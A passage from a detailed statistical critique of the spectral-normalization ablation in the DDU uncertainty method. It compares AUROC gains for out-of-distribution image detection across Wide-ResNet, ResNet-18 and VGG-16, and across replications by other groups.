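A gain of 0.40 or 0.45 points is small. It lowers the share of wrongly ordered pairs of familiar and unfamiliar images, which is about 9%, by less than half a point. The gain of 1.78 points on SVHN matters more because it cuts that share almost in half, from 3.92% to 2.14%. The gain of 5.00 points is substantial. It lowers the share from 21.87% to 16.87%, and without it the density score would be a worse choice than the softmax entropy it is meant to replace.

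Even the small gains can change which method scores higher. Mukhoti and colleagues compare DDU with a deep ensemble of five separately trained networks without SN. They score the ensemble both by the entropy of its average prediction and by the disagreement among its members. On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, the better of these scores reaches an AUROC of 97.73%, above the density score without SN and slightly below the density score with it. The ensemble also falls between the two density scores on both Tiny-ImageNet pairs. So the claim that DDU can match an ensemble with a fraction of the computation depends a good deal on SN, even where SN adds little to the AUROC.

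The word "minimal" also fits badly with the paper's introduction, where Mukhoti and colleagues call regularization of the feature space crucial. They suggest as an explanation that the residual connections may provide most of this regularization. That may be true, but this comparison can't show it, because the networks with and without SN both have residual connections. A small effect of SN is equally compatible with ordinary training producing good features in almost any network.

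### Differences in units of their error

Each AUROC comes with a ± value. If these values are standard errors s₁ and s₂, and the runs are independent, the difference between the two arms' AUROCs has a standard error of √(s₁² + s₂²). Chance variation between runs would rarely produce a difference more than about twice this standard error.

| Trained on | OOD set | Density score, no SN | Density score, SN | Gain from SN | Combined error | Ratio |
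|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 96.08 ± 0.25 | 97.86 ± 0.19 | +1.78 | 0.31 | 5.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 90.94 ± 0.03 | 91.34 ± 0.04 | +0.40 | 0.05 | 8.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny-ImageNet | 90.62 ± 0.05 | 91.07 ± 0.05 | +0.45 | 0.07 | 6.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 87.54 ± 0.61 | 87.53 ± 0.62 | −0.01 | 0.87 | 0.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | 78.13 ± 0.08 | 83.13 ± 0.06 | +5.00 | 0.10 | 50 |

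Four of the five differences are far too large to be chance variation between runs. The fourth row is inconclusive because its combined error is so large that SN could have a true effect of up to about 1.7 points in either direction.

The captions give the number of runs but don't define the ± values, which could be standard errors or standard deviations. The test accuracies suggest that they are standard errors. For CIFAR-10 without SN, the accuracy is 95.98 ± 0.02%, and 0.02 points is two of the 10,000 test images. If this were a standard deviation, the 25 networks would each have mislabelled about 400 images but typically differed from the average by only two, which is hard to believe of networks trained separately. If it is a standard error, the standard deviation is √25 = 5 times as large, or about ten images, which is much more plausible. The conclusion doesn't depend on this, because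 if the values were standard deviations, the standard errors would be a fifth as large and the ratios five times as high.

The distinction matters more to anyone repeating the experiment with only a few runs. If the values are standard errors, single runs on CIFAR-10 against SVHN have standard deviations of about 1.25 points without SN and 0.95 with it. Assuming roughly normal variation, if one network were trained with SN and one without, the one without would score higher about one time in eight. On CIFAR-100 against SVHN, the standard deviations are about 3 points, so comparing two single networks would provide almost no evidence about SN.

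### The first version of the experiment

An earlier version of the same ablation gives smaller gains. Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deterministic Neural Networks with Inductive Biases Capture Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty*, reported results for networks trained on CIFAR-10 in February 2021. The density scores from the two versions compare like this:

| Arm | SVHN, February 2021 | SVHN, published | CIFAR-100, February 2021 | CIFAR-100, published |
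|---|---|---|---|---|
| No SN | 97.28 ± 0.21 | 96.08 ± 0.25 | 91.51 ± 0.05 | 90.94 ± 0.03 |
| SN | 97.90 ± 0.22 | 97.86 ± 0.19 | 91.77 ± 0.05 | 91.34 ± 0.04 |
| Gain from SN | +0.62 | +1.78 | +0.26 | +0.40 |

The gain on SVHN almost tripled, mostly because the result without SN fell by 1.20 points. DDU's result, with SN, barely changed. In the first version, the gain on SVHN was only 2.0 times its combined error, and the gain on CIFAR-100 was 3.7 times.

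This history also explains the word "minimal". Mukhoti and colleagues first used it for gains of 0.62 and 0.26 points, which was reasonable. They kept the sentence in the later version, where the gain on SVHN was larger and new experiments on CIFAR-100 included the gain of 5.00 points.

The changes between the versions are much larger than the quoted errors can explain. On SVHN, the drop in the arm without SN is 3.7 times the combined error of the two averages. With CIFAR-100 as the OOD set, the results in the two arms fell by 0.57 and 0.43 points, or 9.8 and 6.7 times their combined errors. Test accuracy in the arm with SN also fell, from 96.38% to 95.97%, a drop of about eight times the combined error.

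This can happen because a standard error only measures the variation between runs that share a setup. We can write an average result as

result = true average + effect of the shared setup + average of the random variation between runs

Adding runs shrinks the last term but not the middle one. All the runs in a batch use the same code and the same split of the training data, for example, so if either changes in the next batch, the results of all its runs shift together. Both versions list the same optimiser, learning-rate schedule and 350 epochs, so the relevant change must be in something they don't list. A different Gaussian fit could not fully explain it, since the test accuracy does not depend on the fit.

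A shared effect that moves both arms equally cancels out of the difference between them. This roughly happened with CIFAR-100 as the OOD set, where both arms fell by about half a point and SN's gain changed by only 0.14 points, or 1.6 times the combined error of the two gains. A gain of 0.3 or 0.4 points on this pair therefore looks small but reproducible. On SVHN, the effect did not cancel and the gain changed by 1.16 points, so 1.78 is better treated as the upper end of a range that starts around 0.6 than as a measurement accurate to 0.3.

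### SN also changes the softmax scores

If SN works by preserving distances in feature space, it should help the Gaussian density score most, because that score uses all the feature dimensions. The two baselines, softmax entropy and softmax density, use only the logits. Softmax density is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of the logits, and a low value is a sign of unfamiliarity, as with the Gaussian density score. The table shows how much SN changed the AUROC of each score in the published experiment.

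| Trained on | OOD set | Softmax entropy | Softmax density | Gaussian density score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | −0.39 | −0.25 | +1.78 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | +0.63 | +0.89 | +0.40 |
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny-ImageNet | +0.65 | +0.85 | +0.45 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | +7.95 | +8.41 | −0.01 |
| CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | +1.04 | +1.16 | +5.00 |

In three of the five pairs, spectral normalization helped softmax entropy more than the density score. The average gain is 2.0 points for softmax entropy and 1.5 for the density score. One large value dominates each average, but the median gain is also larger for softmax entropy, at 0.65 points compared with 0.45.

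The largest effect in the table is on CIFAR-100 against SVHN, where SN raised the softmax entropy result from 77.42% to 85.37%. SN seems to have done this by changing how the logits respond to information the features already contained. The density score reached 87.54% on the networks without SN, so their features held enough information to separate house numbers from familiar images better than softmax entropy did even with SN. This rules out the simple explanation that softmax entropy improved because SN prevented feature collapse.

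SN also made the CIFAR-100 networks slightly better classifiers. Their test accuracy rose from 80.26% to 80.98%, a gain of 8.5 times the combined error, and their predicted probabilities matched their accuracy somewhat more closely. A useful regularizer would be expected to do this, and some of the improvement in detection may result from it. Better accuracy can't explain the detection gains for the CIFAR-10 networks, whose accuracy was 95.98% without SN and 95.97% with it. On SVHN, SN improved only the density score for these networks. This result best fits the bi-Lipschitz argument, but it also changed the most between the two versions. In the first version, SN improved detection with softmax entropy on SVHN too, from 92.99% to 95.37%, although the error on the first figure is 1.8 points.

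A further comparison suggests that SN and residual connections are not enough to produce DDU's results. SNGP is an earlier method that uses both, but replaces the softmax layer with an approximate Gaussian process, a model designed to become less certain far from the training data. Mukhoti and colleagues fitted their class Gaussians to the features of SNGP networks and obtained the following AUROCs:

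| Trained on | OOD set | Softmax network, no SN | SNGP network, SN | Softmax network, SN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 96.08 | 96.47 | 97.86 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 90.94 | 89.97 | 91.34 |
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny-ImageNet | 90.62 | 90.30 | 91.07 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 87.54 | 87.34 | 87.53 |
| CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | 78.13 | 79.62 | 83.13 |

The SNGP networks have SN, but in four of the five rows their results are closer to those of the softmax networks without it than to those with it. In the remaining row, all three are about the same. SNGP also differs from DDU in other training details, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the output layer, but it does show that changing how the network learns can lower AUROC as much as removing SN.

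### A problem with the Gaussian fit on CIFAR-100

The five-point gain may have more to do with the Gaussian fit than with feature collapse. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, and Wide-ResNet-28-10 has 640 features. After we subtract the class mean, 500 feature vectors span at most 499 dimensions, so the training images of a class have no variance in at least 141 directions. The class covariance matrix therefore has no inverse, and the Gaussian density is undefined.

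The usual remedy is jitter, a small constant ε added to the diagonal of the covariance matrix. AWS Fortuna's *Source code for fortuna.ood_detection.ddu*, which adapts the released DDU code for the Gaussian fit, lists candidate values from zero to 0.1. If a new image's features differ from the class mean by δ in a direction where the 500 training images happened not to vary, the log density falls by δ²/(2ε). With δ = 0.1, that is 0.05 for ε = 0.1 but 50 for ε = 0.0001. With a small ε, the score therefore depends mostly on these directions, even though familiar test images will also differ from the mean in them.

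Jitter also makes the score sensitive to the scale of the features, because doubling every feature quadruples δ² but leaves ε unchanged. SN could therefore change the AUROC just by rescaling the features, even if it preserved no more information about the input.

This would help explain why the density score did worse than softmax entropy in only one row of the first table, and why the training set in that row is CIFAR-100. It is not a complete explanation, because the same Gaussians gave almost identical results for the two arms on SVHN. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, so it avoids the problem, at least in this form. Scoring the existing CIFAR-100 networks with several values of ε, or with fewer feature dimensions, would show how much of the five-point difference remains.

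### Did the two arms have the same architecture?

An ablation that isolates the effect of SN would keep DDU's average pooling and leaky ReLU in the model without SN. Mukhoti and colleagues do not make clear whether they did this.

Mukhoti and colleagues say in their introduction that DDU changes nothing in the architecture beyond SN, but in their description of the method they say they also make minor changes to the residual block. The ablation lists residual connections, SN and the Gaussian density as the components that vary, but not pooling or the activation. Read literally, this means the other components are the same in both arms.

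However, the arm without SN also serves as the paper's ordinary softmax baseline. The accuracy, AUROC and error values agree to the last digit, so these are the same 25 networks. An ordinary baseline would normally be a standard Wide-ResNet, without DDU's changes. The first version says only that all the baselines use Wide-ResNet-28-10, which could mean either design. AWS Fortuna's adaptation of the released code doesn't show which design was used, because it covers the Gaussian fit, not the network.

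If the baseline was a standard Wide-ResNet, the gains attributed to SN are the combined effect of SN, the pooling and leaky ReLU. Mukhoti and colleagues say that the pooling and leaky ReLU improve the uncertainty estimates without reducing accuracy. If so, SN's contribution would be smaller than the figures above. Leaky ReLU could also affect the Gaussian fit directly, because it leaves a little variance in units that ReLU would set to zero for every training image of a class. Training another model with the modified blocks but without SN would isolate SN's effect.

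I can't make a reliable guess from the wording alone, so I treat the gains as upper estimates of what SN contributes, assuming the other two changes do no harm.

### Other networks lack the arm without SN

Mukhoti and colleagues also tested ResNet-50, ResNet-110 and DenseNet-121. For these networks, they report softmax scores without SN and the density score with SN, but no density score without SN. We can therefore calculate only the total gain of DDU over softmax entropy, in percentage points:

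| Network | CIFAR-10 vs SVHN | CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 vs Tiny-ImageNet | CIFAR-100 vs SVHN | CIFAR-100 vs Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide-ResNet-28-10 | +3.42 | +1.95 | +2.65 | +10.11 | +1.60 |
| ResNet-50 | +0.97 | +1.07 | +0.80 | +6.02 | +2.28 |
| ResNet-110 | +2.36 | +1.38 | +1.11 | +6.62 | +2.45 |
| DenseNet-121 | +2.21 | +3.29 | +2.71 | +2.58 | +0.75 |

DDU does better than softmax entropy in every case, but the Wide-ResNet results show that the total gain does not indicate how much SN contributed. None of the 10.11-point gain comes from SN, while the 1.60-point gain combines a loss of 3.40 with a gain of 5.00. The 6.02-point gain for ResNet-50 could follow either pattern. DDU also raised that network's accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 77.91% to 79.26%, so part of the gain may come from better classification.

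The ImageNet experiments have a similar gap. Mukhoti and colleagues tested ResNet-50 on ImageNet-O, a set of images from outside the ImageNet classes used for training. Softmax entropy had an AUROC of 51.42%, barely better than chance, and the density score reached 71.29%. They give a single accuracy for the network, which suggests that both scores come from the same trained models. The gain of almost 20 points would then be due to the density score alone, and the results don't show how much SN added to it.

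DenseNet-121 would be a particularly useful network for the missing comparison. Its blocks don't add their input to their output but place the two side by side, so that a block returns the pair (x, f(x)). The squared distance between two outputs is then

‖x₁ − x₂‖² + ‖f(x₁) − f(x₂)‖²

This is never smaller than ‖x₁ − x₂‖² for any f. So even without SN, a DenseNet block cannot shrink distances, although the layers between blocks can. If SN helps mainly by limiting how far a residual branch can cancel its shortcut, it should help DenseNet less than Wide-ResNet. Since the softmax baselines already exist for all three networks, the missing results would require new Gaussian fits but no new training.

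## Repeat ablations by other groups

At least two outside studies repeat the original test directly, training one residual architecture with and without SN and fitting class-wise Gaussians to both versions. One covers six OOD sets, while the other covers a single pair of datasets that is too easy to show a difference of the size in question. Several other studies compare models with and without SN, but they also change something else or use a different score.

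### ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10

In *Function Space Diversity for Uncertainty Prediction via Repulsive Last-Layer Ensembles*, Steger, Knoll and colleagues (2024) attach several linear output layers to one shared network and train them to disagree on images from outside the training set. The amount of disagreement is the uncertainty score. Since the method can be applied to a network someone else has already trained, they wanted to know whether that network needs SN.

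They trained ResNet-18, a smaller residual network with 512 features, on CIFAR-10 without SN, with c = 3 and with c = 7, and averaged each result over five runs. They scored these networks with both DDU's Gaussian density and their own method. Besides the usual OOD sets, they used Places365 (scene photographs), Texture (textured surfaces) and FakeData (random noise), and they count these three as far-OOD. The table gives AUROC in percent and gains in percentage points.

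| OOD set | Softmax entropy, no SN | Density, no SN | Density, c = 3 | Density, c = 7 | Gain from the density score | Further gain from SN, c = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (near) | 88.39 | 88.96 | 89.03 | 88.96 | +0.57 | +0.07 |
| Tiny-ImageNet (near) | 88.29 | 89.23 | 89.23 | 89.23 | +0.94 | 0.00 |
| Places365 (far) | 89.09 | 90.70 | 90.66 | 90.58 | +1.61 | −0.04 |
| Texture (far) | 90.39 | 95.62 | 95.56 | 95.68 | +5.23 | −0.06 |
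| SVHN (far) | 94.51 | 93.61 | 94.59 | 94.81 | −0.90 | +0.98 |
| FakeData (far) | 94.34 | 99.99 | 99.99 | 99.98 | +5.65 | 0.00 |

SN made no practical difference on five of the six sets. On FakeData the density score was already almost perfect without SN, but on the other four it could have improved substantially. Averaged over all six sets, switching from softmax entropy to the density score added 2.2 points, and SN added a further 0.16. Nearly all of the SN gain came from SVHN. Test accuracy was 95.04% without SN and 95.06% with c = 3, so neither version was a meaningfully better classifier.

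SVHN is the exception. Without SN, the density score did worse there than softmax entropy, and with SN it did marginally better. SN also lowered the softmax entropy result by 0.41 points while raising the density result. Mukhoti and colleagues found the same combination on this pair, with a loss of 0.39 for softmax entropy and a larger gain for the density score. This gives some support to the idea that SN has a specific effect on the features on SVHN, although both softmax changes are small enough to be chance.

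Steger and colleagues conclude that SN makes little difference and that this justifies adding uncertainty scores to ordinary pretrained residual networks. Their conclusion is about their own ensemble. When they trained its output layers to disagree on CIFAR-100 images, SN with a cap of 3 changed the AUROC by at most 0.17 points on any OOD set. When they used Tiny-ImageNet images instead, the changes ranged from −0.63 to +0.89 points, so "little difference" fits that version less well. The DDU results also suggest that SN makes little difference to the density score, except on SVHN.

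### Could five runs have detected the original effect?

Steger and colleagues give no error values for this ablation, but we can estimate them from the spread between runs in other experiments. If single runs in the two arms have standard deviations s₁ and s₂, the difference between their five-run averages has a standard error of √((s₁² + s₂²)/5).

We can estimate the spread between runs from two papers. In their main experiment, Steger and colleagues trained ten Wide-ResNets on CIFAR-10 and report standard deviations for DDU of 0.37 points on SVHN and 0.46 on CIFAR-100. If the errors Mukhoti and colleagues give are standard errors over 25 runs, they imply standard deviations for the two arms of about 1.25 and 0.95 points on SVHN, and 0.15 and 0.20 on CIFAR-100. All these figures come from Wide-ResNets, so they are only a rough guide to the spread for ResNet-18.

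| OOD set | Gain from SN, c = 3 | Standard error, first source | Standard error, second source |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | +0.98 | 0.23 | 0.70 |
| CIFAR-100 | +0.07 | 0.29 | 0.11 |

The gain on SVHN is either 4.2 or 1.4 times its standard error, depending on which estimate of the spread is right, so it could be a clear effect or ordinary variation between runs. The gain on CIFAR-100 is indistinguishable from zero under either estimate. It is distinguishable from the 0.40 points in the original ablation if the standard error is 0.11, but not if it is 0.29. If the larger spread is right, an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 0.40 points would require about 21 runs per arm.

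The experiment makes it unlikely that SN improves near-OOD detection by a full point or more on CIFAR-100 or Tiny-ImageNet for this network, but it can't prove that SN has no effect.

### What the looser cap adds

The arm with c = 7 is a further check on the bi-Lipschitz argument, under which a tighter cap should help more. However, the density score was 0.22 points higher with the looser cap on SVHN and nearly the same with both caps on the other sets.

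A cap of 7 may be too loose to constrain most layers, which would make the c = 7 arm effectively a second arm without SN. The 1.20-point difference between the two arms on SVHN would then be due to chance, and it is larger than the apparent gain from c = 3. Pooling the two arms would give an average of 94.21% without SN and reduce that gain to 0.38 points.

Some evidence for this comes from SNGP, the earlier method with an approximate Gaussian process as its output layer, which Steger and colleagues fitted to the same base networks. With c = 7, SNGP's AUROC was within 0.15 points of the result without SN on four of the sets, and within 1.2 on SVHN and FakeData. With c = 3, it rose by 7.20 points on SVHN and 4.07 on Tiny-ImageNet, but fell by 2.13 on Texture. The features evidently changed with a cap of 3 but seem to have changed very little with a cap of 7.

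The change that moved SNGP's results by several points barely affected the density score, possibly because the two methods respond differently to feature scale. A Gaussian process layer commonly compares features at a fixed length scale, so shrinking all the features can change its uncertainty estimates a great deal. For the density score, refitting the class Gaussians cancels out such a change. If this explains the difference, results showing that SN helps SNGP are poor evidence that it helps DDU.

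### Handwritten digits

The other direct comparison is in *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks*. Felix Jimenez and Matthias Katzfuss trained ResNet-18 on the clear and ambiguous digits of Dirty-MNIST, once with SN (c = 3) and once without. They fitted class-wise Gaussians to both versions and used FashionMNIST's clothing images as the far-OOD data. They do not give the number of runs for this comparison.

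The AUROC was 0.99 both with and without SN. This rules out a large effect, but rounding to two decimals could hide a useful one. If the unrounded values were 0.985 without SN and 0.994 with it, SN would have removed more than half of the wrongly ordered pairs. Jimenez and Katzfuss judge from plots of the densities that SN separated the two datasets modestly better.

In the same experiment, SN had a larger effect on a different task, distinguishing clear digits from ambiguous ones. The AUROC of softmax entropy on this task fell from 0.97 without SN to 0.84 with it. Without a number of runs, it is hard to know how much of that drop would recur. But DDU uses softmax entropy to detect ambiguity and the density to detect unfamiliarity, so SN could improve detection of unfamiliar inputs while worsening detection of ambiguous ones.

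### Studies that come close

In *What classifiers know what they don't?*, Belghazi and Lopez-Paz (2021) trained ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 on 266 ImageNet classes, with and without SN, and used 266 other ImageNet classes as OOD data. They searched over the same training settings in both cases and repeated everything for three splits of the training data. This could have been the most informative test, but they could not get competitive results from DDU's class-wise Gaussians, which are among the uncertainty scores they list.

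They suspect that 266 classes are too many for a density score, but how they fitted the Gaussians may matter at least as much. They used the validation set, a random tenth of the original training images, with at most about 130 images per class. ResNet-50 has 2,048 features, so each class covariance has no variance in at least 1,919 directions. CIFAR-100 causes the same problem for Wide-ResNet, but it is much more severe here and could easily hide any effect of SN on the features.

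Their advice that SN is unnecessary is therefore based on other scores. With softmax entropy, SN lowered ResNet-50's AUROC from 86.9% to 85.8%, and ResNet-18's from 81.1% to 80.9%. These results are useful evidence that SN doesn't generally improve classifiers at this scale, but they leave open whether it improves the density score.

Yoon and Kim (2024), in *Uncertainty Estimation by Density Aware Evidential Deep Learning*, report an overall improvement from SN in an ablation on CIFAR-10 with five runs. Their method does use class-wise Gaussians, but not as a score of their own:

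1. Rescale the log density of a new image so that the lowest training density becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, and clip anything outside that range.
2. Multiply the classifier's logits by this number.
3. Apply the exponential function, which gives each class a positive amount of evidence.

An image with a lower density than every training image gets equal evidence for every class. For all other images, the result depends on both the logits and the density, so SN could have improved it through either one. The network is a VGG-16, which has no residual connections. Yoon and Kim's proof that their uncertainty tracks distances between inputs covers only networks built from residual blocks, so it can't explain an improvement in this network. Regularization is a more natural explanation.

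*Meta Learning Low Rank Covariance Factors for Energy-Based Deterministic Uncertainty* (Willette, Lee and colleagues, 2021) isolates the effect of SN, but not for a fitted Gaussian. It studies classifiers that must learn new classes from one or five examples each. One baseline, Protonet, assigns an input to the class with the nearest mean, which is equivalent to giving every class a Gaussian with the same fixed, round covariance. The paper compares Protonet with and without SN on six tasks, measuring calibration error on unfamiliar classes, where lower is better. SN changed the error by between −0.30 and +0.93 points, raising it slightly in five of the six tasks. Only the largest of these differences exceeds the uncertainties reported for its task.

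Their version of DDU fits a covariance to each class, but the main comparison doesn't test this without SN. Calibration error also measures something different from AUROC, because a model can be far too confident on all unfamiliar inputs and still rank them as less certain than the familiar ones.

Two other studies are less directly relevant. *Covariance Last-Layer Ensembles* (2026) adds SN and then a residual connection to a small network trained on five CIFAR-10 classes. With both added, a score based on disagreement between output layers rose from 0.544 to 0.628 on SVHN, but this is not a density score and the gain reflects both changes. *Improving Deep Learning Model Calibration for Cardiac Applications using Deterministic Uncertainty Networks* (2024) aims to improve calibration by applying SN to the fully connected layers of models for heart data. DDU applies SN to the convolutions,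 so even a density comparison on these models would test a different use of SN.

### The differences side by side

The table shows how many percentage points SN added to the density score's AUROC in the original ablation and in the direct comparisons. Both outside studies used c = 3 for these results, and the original most likely did too.

| Trained on | OOD set | Type | Mukhoti and colleagues, Wide-ResNet, 25 runs | Steger and colleagues, ResNet-18, 5 runs | Jimenez and Katzfuss, ResNet-18 |
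|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | near | +0.40 | +0.07 | – |
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny-ImageNet | near | +0.45 | 0.00 | – |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | far | +1.78 | +0.98 | – |
| CIFAR-10 | Places365 | far | – | −0.04 | – |
| CIFAR-10 | Texture | far | – | −0.06 | – |
| CIFAR-10 | FakeData | far | – | 0.00 | – |
| CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | near | +5.00 | – | – |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | far | −0.01 | – | – |
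| Dirty-MNIST | FashionMNIST | far | – | – | less than 1 either way |

SN at this setting sometimes made detection worse, but only by tiny amounts. It seems harmless to the density score and usually has almost no effect. CIFAR-10 against SVHN is the only dataset pair with a sizeable gain in both CIFAR-10 studies. Even there, SN removed about 15% of the wrongly ordered input pairs in ResNet-18, compared with almost half in Wide-ResNet.

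The gain on SVHN does not extend to far-OOD data in general, since Places365 and Texture show no similar gain. Anyone who attributes it to the greater distance of far-OOD images would have to explain why distance helps with SVHN but not with Texture. The gain may depend on something particular to SVHN, such as its smooth, low-contrast images, but none of these experiments tests that.

On the near-OOD pairs, the small gains in Wide-ResNet almost disappear in ResNet-18. The architecture could be responsible, or the original arms may also have differed in DDU's pooling and leaky ReLU, which could have produced part of the gain. Steger and colleagues used the released DDU implementation and describe SN as the only thing they varied. If their arms did share the other modifications, we would expect smaller gains.

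No other group reports a result comparable to the five-point gain on CIFAR-100 against Tiny-ImageNet. Steger and colleagues applied DDU to Wide-ResNets trained on CIFAR-100 with SN, but they had no matching arm without it. Their density score reached only 54.14% on Tiny-ImageNet and 70.67% on SVHN, compared with 83.13% and 87.53% in the original experiment. Nominally the same method thus scored 29 and 17 points lower when another group ran it, even with SN. The larger drop is almost six times the largest gain anyone has attributed to SN. Some detail of the training or the Gaussian fit must matter far more than SN on CIFAR-100, which makes it difficult to generalise from the five-point gain.

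The few direct comparisons all use image classifiers trained on 32-by-32 colour images or handwritten digits, so they don't show what SN does for text, medical scans, object detection or tables of data. The outside groups also built on the released DDU code, so an error in that code could affect every study in the table. None of the comparisons includes a coefficient below 1, where the bi-Lipschitz proof applies. They also lack an arm with a different regularizer, such as the extra weight decay that *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (2026) uses as a control for other uncertainty methods. Without such an arm, even a reliable gain on SVHN would not show whether SN helped by preserving distances or simply by restraining the weights.

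## What residual connections contribute

Mukhoti and colleagues suggest that residual connections may contribute more than SN to Wide-ResNet's good detection performance. Their Wide-ResNet ablation can't test this, because both of its arms have residual connections. A test requires networks without these connections, preferably both with and without SN.

### Spectral normalization on VGG-16

VGG-16 is a 16-layer network without residual connections, so each layer passes its output only to the next. Mukhoti and colleagues trained it with and without SN, again with 25 runs each. The table gives the AUROC of the density score in percent. The last column is SN's gain on Wide-ResNet minus its gain on VGG-16, with a ± value that combines the errors of all four averages.

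| Trained on | OOD set | VGG-16, no SN | VGG-16, SN | Gain on VGG-16 | Gain on Wide-ResNet | Difference between the gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 89.25 ± 0.36 | 89.62 ± 0.37 | +0.37 | +1.78 | 1.41 ± 0.60 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 86.55 ± 0.10 | 86.37 ± 0.14 | −0.18 | +0.40 | 0.58 ± 0.18 |
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny-ImageNet | 86.78 ± 0.09 | 86.63 ± 0.11 | −0.15 | +0.45 | 0.60 ± 0.16 |
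| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 75.65 ± 0.95 | 75.99 ± 1.23 | +0.34 | −0.01 | −0.35 ± 1.78 |
| CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | 74.32 ± 1.73 | 74.06 ± 1.67 | −0.26 | +5.00 | 5.26 ± 2.41 |

SN did not measurably improve the density score on VGG-16. All five changes are about as large as their combined errors or smaller, and three are declines.

By the bi-Lipschitz argument, SN should help more in a network with residual connections, and it did in four of the five pairs. For the CIFAR-10 models, the differences between the gains are 2.3, 3.2 and 3.8 times their errors. The same networks produced all three rows, so these results are not independent. The CIFAR-100 rows add little evidence because the VGG-16 errors are so large.

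The different starting points don't explain why Wide-ResNet gained more. Gaining one point is harder at 96% than at 89%, so comparing gains in points, if anything, understates how much more SN helps Wide-ResNet. On SVHN, SN removed 45% of the wrongly ordered pairs for Wide-ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 and 3% for VGG-16.

This is some of the best evidence for the bi-Lipschitz argument, but there are three reasons for caution. First, the Wide-ResNet gain on SVHN was only 0.62 points in the February 2021 version of the experiment, which did not include VGG-16 with SN. If we subtract the published VGG-16 gain anyway, the difference falls from 1.41 to 0.25 points, well within its error. With CIFAR-100 as the OOD set, the same calculation gives 0.44 instead of 0.58, so the near-OOD result is more stable.

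DDU's other architectural changes could also produce this pattern. It is unclear whether the Wide-ResNet without SN kept DDU's average pooling on the shortcuts. If it did not, the gain on Wide-ResNet includes any benefit from that pooling. VGG-16 has no shortcuts, so it could not have benefited, and the gains could differ between the networks even if SN had the same effect on both.

Finally, the cap may have been inactive in VGG-16. If no layer's estimated norm ever exceeded it, the network would train identically with and without SN. The softmax results suggest that SN had some effect, since softmax entropy improved on all five pairs, by 0.16 to 1.78 points, although most of these gains are less than twice their combined errors. If the gains are real, SN acted as a mild regularizer in VGG-16 without improving the density score, as we would expect if SN improves that score only in networks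 with residual connections. Measuring the norms of the trained layers would show how often the cap was active.

Overall, the predicted interaction is probably present for the CIFAR-10 models, but on the near-OOD pairs it is worth only about half a point.

### VGG-16 and Wide-ResNet differ in more than shortcuts

For the CIFAR-10 models, the gap between the two architectures is much larger than any effect of SN. AUROC on SVHN rises by 8.61 points from VGG-16 without SN to Wide-ResNet with it. Changing the architecture accounts for 6.83 of these points if it is done before adding SN and 8.24 if it is done after. If the residual connections were responsible for all of the gain from changing the architecture, Mukhoti and colleagues' suggestion would clearly be right.

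However, the networks differ in many other ways. Wide-ResNet-28-10 has 28 layers and 640 final features, while VGG-16 has 16 layers and 512 final features. The usual VGG-16 for images of this size halves the resolution five times, while Wide-ResNet halves it twice, so VGG-16 could lose more information even if it had residual connections. Wide-ResNet also classifies more accurately, with 96.0% test accuracy against 93.6% on CIFAR-10 and 80.3% against 73.5% on CIFAR-100.

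Mukhoti and colleagues attribute VGG-16's lower density scores to feature collapse. They say only that residual connections "can be a contributing factor towards good performance in general". Differences in depth, width and downsampling could also lower VGG-16's scores, so its results don't measure how much residual connections contribute.

The softmax scores are another reason not to attribute the whole gap to residual connections. The next table shows Wide-ResNet's lead over VGG-16, in percentage points of AUROC, when neither has SN.

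| Trained on | OOD set | Lead with the density score | Lead with softmax entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 6.83 | 8.68 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 4.39 | 6.91 |
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny-ImageNet | 3.84 | 5.35 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 11.89 | 0.69 |
| CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | 3.81 | 5.10 |

In four of the five pairs, changing the architecture helps softmax entropy more than the density score. This suggests that Wide-ResNet is a better network for detection with either score. Feature collapse could still be the cause, since the softmax layer uses the same features and could also benefit if they preserve more of the input. The fourth row fits the collapse explanation best, because only the density score improves much there.

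The same results show that the density score can be useful without SN or residual connections. Replacing softmax entropy with the density score adds 3.5 to 4.1 points in the VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10 without SN, but only 1.6 to 2.2 points in the Wide-ResNet without SN. If the Gaussian fit needed residual connections to work at all, we would expect the larger gain in the Wide-ResNet.

On CIFAR-100, the density score does slightly worse than softmax entropy in VGG-16, but the Gaussian fit may be the cause. For Tiny-ImageNet, the error is 1.73 points for the density score and 0.05 for softmax entropy, although both come from the same networks. VGG-16's 512 features slightly outnumber the 500 training images per class, which makes a covariance matrix especially hard to invert reliably.

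Mukhoti and colleagues also point out that VGG-16's density score never beats an ensemble of VGG-16 networks, which reaches 92.80% on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, for example. They take this as further evidence that density fails when features collapse. But the Wide-ResNet without SN, which has residual connections, also scores below its own ensemble on all three CIFAR-10 pairs, so losing to an ensemble is weak evidence that a network lacks residual connections.

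A fairer comparison is with the ResNet-18 that Steger and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 without SN. It is close to VGG-16 in depth and also has 512 features. Its accuracy was 95.04%, about midway between those of the other two networks.

| OOD set | VGG-16 | ResNet-18 | Wide-ResNet-28-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 89.25 | 93.61 | 96.08 |
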